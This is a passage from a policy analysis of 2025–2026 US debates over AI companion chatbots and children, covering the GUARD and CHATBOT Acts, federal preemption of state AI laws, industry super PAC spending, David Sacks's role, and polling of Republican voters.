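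After the vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, objected in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* that the bill treats 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike, that teenagers can get around many age checks, and that the patchwork of state laws would remain because the bill doesn't preempt them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group, adds in *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* that compliance costs would shield large companies from smaller competitors. Andreessen makes the same argument about startups, but CEI uses it against a national rule.

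The coalition responds to the argument about parents by saying that companies have more power than parents over what a child sees. The evidence from Meta and TikTok partly supports this. If most parents never use the controls, the law should make the safe setting the default. But that doesn't justify overruling a parent who has thought about it and wants to say yes. To justify that, the coalition needs Toscano's view that simulated friendship is bad for children in itself.

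Littlejohn and Hiner say age checks are now "cheap, easy, secure, and effective." The Discord breach makes "secure" hard to accept without qualification. The bill's limits on keeping and sharing the data would reduce the damage from a breach, but a company has to hold the data at least briefly to check it.

ITIF's alternative would avoid most of this. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that phones and computers let a parent mark a child's account once, and that apps with age-restricted content check for the mark and block the child. The GUARD Act already lets companies rely on age information from a phone's operating system, so the two plans are closer than the rhetoric makes them seem. If nobody has indicated a user's age, Ambrose's system would let that user in, while the GUARD Act would keep them out until they proved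 they were an adult.

The constitutional dispute depends largely on which precedent applies. Littlejohn and Hiner rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography. Huddleston and Londoño cite the Supreme Court's rejection of limits on children's access to violent video games. States have long had the power to keep sexual material from minors, so *Paxton* supports the bill where a companion offers sexual content. A companion that only simulates friendship seems closer to the video game case, if courts treat its output as protected speech. Cato's claim that the bill is "almost certainly" unconstitutional is probably too confident, but *Paxton* doesn't settle the question in the coalition's favor either.

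### The Cruz–Schatz bill

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the 2025 moratorium, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, two days before the committee vote. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, it sets its age limit at 13 instead of 18 and doesn't require age verification. Companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents read their children's chat logs and set time limits. The bill would override conflicting state laws but let states pass their own protections for children under 13. OpenAI praised it as "a strong step toward a much-needed federal framework."

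The bill gives parents the choice that the GUARD Act denies them, but it is weakest when parents don't know there is anything to supervise. Its age limit would not have kept out Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died, or Juliana, the Colorado girl, who was 13 when she began using chatbots. Chat logs might have alerted Juliana's parents, but they thought she was texting friends, and parents who believe that are unlikely to look for a family account.

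Some opponents of Hawley's bill also object to this one. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI.

### The industry's political money

Andreessen's side has also spent heavily on elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments and a plan to back Sacks's approach to regulation.

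Leading the Future had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races by early December 2026, according to its page on Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz together gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The four donors supplied about 93 percent of the money.

The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It spent the other $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. It spent nothing against any Republican, so the election did not show whether a family-first Republican would suffer politically for opposing the industry.

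Bores lost his primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November the network's biggest general-election bet, Republican Darline Graham, lost South Carolina's Senate race to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Stan puts the network's remaining cash at just over $20 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

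Some donors had lost interest before the vote. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Wins and losses may understate the money's effect, though, because they don't show whether it frightened a legislator into dropping a bill. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that the network copied a crypto super PAC that built a war chest and punished opponents.

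### Sacks's change of role

On March 26, 2026, six days after the framework came out, Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that he was no longer AI czar. He had been a special government employee, which let him keep working in the private sector but limited his service to 130 days, and he said he had "used up that time." He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council's members include Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks said the move would let him advise on a wider range of technology, but that he would not be coordinating federal agencies.

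Toscano told The Verge that Sacks "has been a political disaster," in a story reposted as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He said that Sacks had failed to get preemption, had set the White House against its own voters and had kept it from "simple wins like child safety." Part of the grievance was about Utah. Sacks had indicated that the December order would not be used against child-safety rules, but the White House then told Utah lawmakers that a Republican AI bill was "unfixable," according to the Institute for Family Studies.

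Steve Bannon had reached a similar conclusion in December, before the move. Critics were then attacking the ethics waivers that let Sacks make AI policy while he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings and that the job had cost him money. Bannon told NPR that the conflicts of interest bothered him less than Sacks's "judgment," and accused Sacks of ignoring public safety.

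Toscano is right that preemption had failed twice in Congress by then, but that doesn't show that Sacks lost his job because of it. An administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal that his term had ended under the 130-day limit; he had not served the days consecutively. The Verge noted that he had publicly urged Trump to find an "off-ramp" from the war with Iran a week earlier, but offered no evidence that he left because of this.

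Sacks kept much of his influence anyway. In May, Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary system for government agencies to test advanced models before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he postponed it after Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg called him. That same week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter asking for government testing.

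No single official has clearly taken Sacks's place. Kratsios became the public face of the legislative framework. By May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies argued over which of them should test such models.

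## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

By the spring of 2026, the two sides' stated positions were fairly close. The White House said it wanted children protected, and IFS had accepted that Congress might override some state laws. They still disagreed about whether preemption would leave children worse off, how much state laws burden companies, and what Republican voters think about these issues.

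### Can children be protected if Congress preempts state laws?

A federal law as strong as the best state law would cover every child in the country, including those in the 42 states that had no chatbot law at the end of 2025. The family-first groups accept this, but they doubt that Washington would pass such a law before overriding the state laws. Events since December 2025 have given them some grounds for that doubt.

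Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them. It also directed Sacks and Trump's science adviser to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on a few subjects, starting with "child safety protections."

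That exemption covers only the draft law. Sacks had indicated that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, but the order doesn't bar the task force from suing over one or the Commerce Department from listing one.

It was tested two months later in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, had introduced HB 286. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The bill applied only to models trained with the most computing power and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PYMNTS. It passed its committee unanimously.

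On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), says the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." It doesn't specify any provision the administration objects to or suggest a change. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, pushed back at a conference in Washington, arguing that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). But the Republican majority leader in the Utah House moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

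The Institute for Family Studies accused the White House of having "reneged" on a compromise with red-state lawmakers. That is a fair complaint about Sacks's assurance but a weaker one about the order, because the memo used none of the order's powers and HB 286 was only partly a child-safety bill. A separate Utah bill on companion chatbots was still moving quickly while Fiefia's stalled, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. So the White House may have objected to the rules for model developers and not to the protections for children. But if so, it could have asked Fiefia to keep the child-protection plans and drop the rest, instead of calling the bill unfixable.

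In June the administration offered a trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate vote against the 2025 moratorium, was writing the text. Her office promised that the text would contain no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety," according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. White House officials also consulted family-first groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and met separately with technology companies.

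The reported package looks a lot like the coalition's slogan, "no preemption without protection," but its protections and its preemption concern different products. KOSA's central requirement applies to social media platforms such as Instagram, and the package did not include the GUARD Act. Depending on the wording, states could have lost the power to regulate AI companions for three years in exchange for better rules on social media.

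The House instead passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 to 117, eleven votes more than the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would require pornography sites to verify ages. An earlier version had passed committee in March on a party-line vote, and the National Parents Union complained in its *NPU Poll* (2026) that it would "dismantle stronger state laws already protecting children." To win Democratic votes, the committee's leaders rewrote the preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

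The final bill also left out language preempting state AI laws, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes. Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Both descriptions could be right, because if a clause spares only state laws that are stricter than the federal one, courts have to decide which laws are stricter and which are merely different.

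Senators also objected that the House version of KOSA requires only "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms. Their version contains a "duty of care," a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own bills. McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, lists four: KOSA, the SCREEN Act on age checks for pornography, the Youth AI Privacy Act, and the Cruz–Schatz CHATBOT Act with its family accounts. The two chambers planned to negotiate in the fall, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

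There is no sign that they had agreed on anything by early December. HB 286 was dead, and the June trade does not appear to have become law. The House package had passed one chamber, and the Senate bills had cleared committee.

The wording of a preemption clause would settle much of this dispute. Joel Thayer, who runs the Digital Progress Institute, sets out the choices for the Daily Signal. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, distinguishes three:

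- A federal floor sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them.
- Conflict preemption removes only the state laws that interfere with the federal one. Thayer prefers this and thinks it is what Blackburn and the White House were discussing.
- Field preemption largely bars states from the subject. He would accept it only in exchange for a much longer list of protections, including KOSA and the GUARD Act.

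Once a clause exists, a lawyer could check whether each existing state chatbot law would survive and, if not, whether the federal law would protect children in that state at least as well. California lets people harmed by a companion chatbot sue. New Hampshire makes operators liable for chatbots that encourage a child to self-harm. A federal law consisting of disclosures and family accounts would offer no equivalent to either. No one could tell from the text alone whether federal officials would enforce the new rules as hard as the states enforce theirs.

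### Is there a patchwork?

The 1,200 state measures Sacks warned about were bills, most of which never pass. IFS responded with *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), which sorts 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 by subject. Hayden drew the laws mostly from the databases of the National Conference of State Legislatures and the tracking firm MultiState, and included any that touched on AI, except those on self-driving vehicles. Many impose no requirements on AI companies, including 43 budget measures and 85 laws that deal mainly with governments' own use of AI or set up committees to study it. Another 82 concern deepfakes.

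The memo cites MultiState's finding that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, or 12 percent. Only 26 of those 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. In a separate count, Hayden found that 33 of his 276 laws, also 12 percent, contain rules specific to those who develop or deploy AI. Twelve states passed those 33 laws. He concludes that this "hardly constitutes a dangerous 'patchwork.'"

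The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked only at bills likely to affect private companies and found 210, of which 20 passed. Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a broad definition and found 219 AI bills signed into law, 62 percent of them in states Trump won. Counts of the AI laws states passed in 2025 therefore include 20, 26, 136 and 219, depending on the definition.

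The Consumer Federation's figure is good evidence against the claim that AI regulation is a blue-state project, but only if regulation is defined broadly. Hayden writes that just "a few" of the 12 states he counts as having rules for developers or deployers are red. The White House's point about partisanship has some merit for the laws that AI companies complain about.

Hayden's count shows that Sacks's number is a poor measure of the problem, but the complaint was about the cost of compliance, which a count of laws can't measure. One law in California, where nearly every AI company has customers, can cost more to comply with than eighty laws against deepfakes. If the 26 and the 33 are comparable, about four-fifths of the laws regulating AI companies date from 2025, which would mean the burden was small but growing fast. This is only a rough indication, because MultiState and Hayden may have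 classified laws differently.

Hayden's better argument is that the laws agree with one another. He finds that states share concerns about transparency, safety and accountability. In *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies used this finding to present the GUARD Act as an extension of what states were already doing. Yet laws can have the same purpose and still require different things. Hayden's own examples show this:

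- California requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human at the start and at regular intervals, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.
- Maine requires disclosure where a reasonable customer might otherwise be deceived.
- Texas forbids AI that encourages self-harm or crime.
- Illinois requires that a licensed professional provide any mental health service, including one offered through AI.

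These differences cost a company less when a single product can satisfy all the laws, which is often possible. If states require reminders at different intervals, for example, the company can use the shortest interval everywhere. Differing definitions are harder to handle, because a startup has to work out in each state whether its product counts as a "companion". Hayden concedes that the laws don't all use the same definitions. In an August 2026 report, ITIF objects mainly to these differing definitions and adds that the laws may not make children any safer, according to StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*.

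The industry's most useful support comes from Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who asked legislators to rework the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination because he feared it would hamper new technology. He also said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators managed only to postpone enforcement until June 30, 2026. Utah's HB 286 supports the White House's case much less well. It covered only developers of the largest models, so the "Little Tech" companies that Andreessen worries about would not have had to comply.

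Researchers could settle the matter with data on what companies of different sizes spend to comply with each state's AI laws, and which products they delayed or withdrew because of those laws. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), from the startup group Engine, also starts by counting bills, more than 1,000 of them. Until someone collects that data, the fairest reading is that companies that make chatbots or very large models face a patchwork, and most others hardly do.

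### What do Republican voters want?

IFS relies heavily on polls. YouGov ran three for it in 2025 that dealt with preemption.

| Poll | Sample | Question | All respondents | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose blocking state AI regulation for ten years | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% unsure | 44% oppose |
| September 2025 | 2,000 adults of voting age | Whether Congress should first stop state AI laws or protect children from AI | 90% protect children | 89% protect children |
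| November 2025 | 1,000 | Support or oppose adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure | 43% oppose, 25% support, 32% unsure |

The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found in November that respondents opposed preemption by 57 percent to 19 percent. Its "3-to-1" headline is therefore accurate, but it leaves out the quarter of respondents who had no view. Among Trump voters the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1, and nearly a third were unsure. If all of those undecided Trump voters adopted the president's position, 57 percent of his voters would favor preemption. IFS also claimed "majorities in every demographic group," which its own figures contradict, since only 43 percent of Trump voters opposed preemption.

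The wording may have added to the opposition, because some people dislike slipping unrelated measures into a defense bill. But Trump voters answered almost the same way in June, when the question didn't mention a defense bill, so their opposition seems real and fairly stable, though shallow.

The September poll is much less informative about preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* prints the full question. Respondents chose between stopping state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" and protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide." This wording heavily favors the second option, and only one in ten chose the first. Congress could also do both, as the White House proposed the following June. The poll has stronger evidence on the simpler question of whether families should be able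 to sue an AI company whose product contributed to harming their child. Among Trump voters, 88 percent agreed that they should.

In January 2026 IFS ran a larger survey with a different company, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). It covered almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in Michigan and five Republican states. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. AI companions for children were opposed by 63 percent, but that figure includes the 23 percent of the whole sample who would allow them in exceptional cases. About 40 percent therefore supported a ban without exceptions, which is what the GUARD Act would impose on minors.

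The survey also included an experiment. Each respondent heard about one candidate, whose party and position on AI the researchers assigned at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but it doesn't correct for errors people make in predicting their own votes, and Toscano and Stone advise treating those answers with caution.

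Supporting liability for companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters in the 17 states where Trump did best turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in the states where he did worst favored such candidates. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were close to neutral. Toscano and Stone nevertheless write that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials," which overlooks their finding about blue-state Republicans.

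They also polled voters on quotes from the tech right without naming the speakers. Thirty-five percent of voters agreed with a statement by Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies can win, and 21 percent disagreed. Voters split almost evenly, 32 to 31 percent, on Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. More voters, 44 percent, agreed with Hawley's warning that AI works against "the working man."

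Polls for other groups also found opposition to preemption. In May 2025 Echelon Insights surveyed likely voters for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety. Nearly three in five opposed the moratorium, including half of Republicans, according to Public Citizen. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 86 percent preferred protecting children online and 7 percent preferred avoiding regulation for the sake of growth, a split almost as lopsided as the one in IFS's poll. Common Sense Media and IFS both opposed the moratorium, so neither is a neutral sponsor, but the share of Republicans opposed in the Echelon poll is close to the 44 percent of Trump voters in IFS's.

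Parents' answers depend more on the question asked. In the National Parents Union's March 2026 poll, 80 percent of Republican-leaning parents wanted the law to require parental permission before a minor uses a chatbot. The GUARD Act doesn't include that requirement.

Polling on AI in schools shows the same sensitivity. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools by 3 to 1* (September 2026) found parents in favor of a pause by that margin, with strong majorities at every level of education. Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) reports a November poll in which 56 percent of parents wanted schools to block students' use of AI entirely. But the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), based on 3,055 parents, found 85 percent in favor of teaching AI safety in school and a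 near-even split, 46 to 41, on whether AI helps or hurts. The title of the National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026) states the opposite conclusion from IFS's. A parent could consistently want both a pause and safety lessons, so these results don't flatly contradict each other, but none of them is a mandate for one policy.

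People may also support a position without basing their vote on it. When IFS asked parents in January what worried them about their children's future, 38 percent chose AI's effect on jobs and 39 percent chose technology changing childhood. More chose health, crime and the quality of education, at 47 to 51 percent. When Fiefia announced HB 286 in Utah, he said 90 percent of the state's voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The state's Republican House still let the bill die, presumably because its members feared the White House more than those voters.

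In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Toscano and Stone had warned in January that politicians who ignored the public's hostility to AI might be "unexpectedly thwarted at the ballot box." The result fits that warning, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. Candidates in both parties also say they want to protect children from chatbots, so voters have little to choose between on that issue. In the South Carolina Senate race, the Democrat nicknamed her opponent after data centers, which suggests that AI can be used against a Republican in a red state. But this is only one race, and people's complaints about data centers are different from their complaints about AI companions.

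A better test of the January finding would check whether Republicans who backed preemption ran further behind Trump's 2024 share than Republicans in similar states who opposed it. A primary in a safe Republican seat would be better still, because voters there could punish a candidate over preemption without electing a Democrat. Pollsters could also ask Republicans about the actual bargain, which is giving up state AI laws for three years in return for national rules protecting children. The IFS polls on preemption asked about giving up the state laws for nothing in return, or made people choose between the two.
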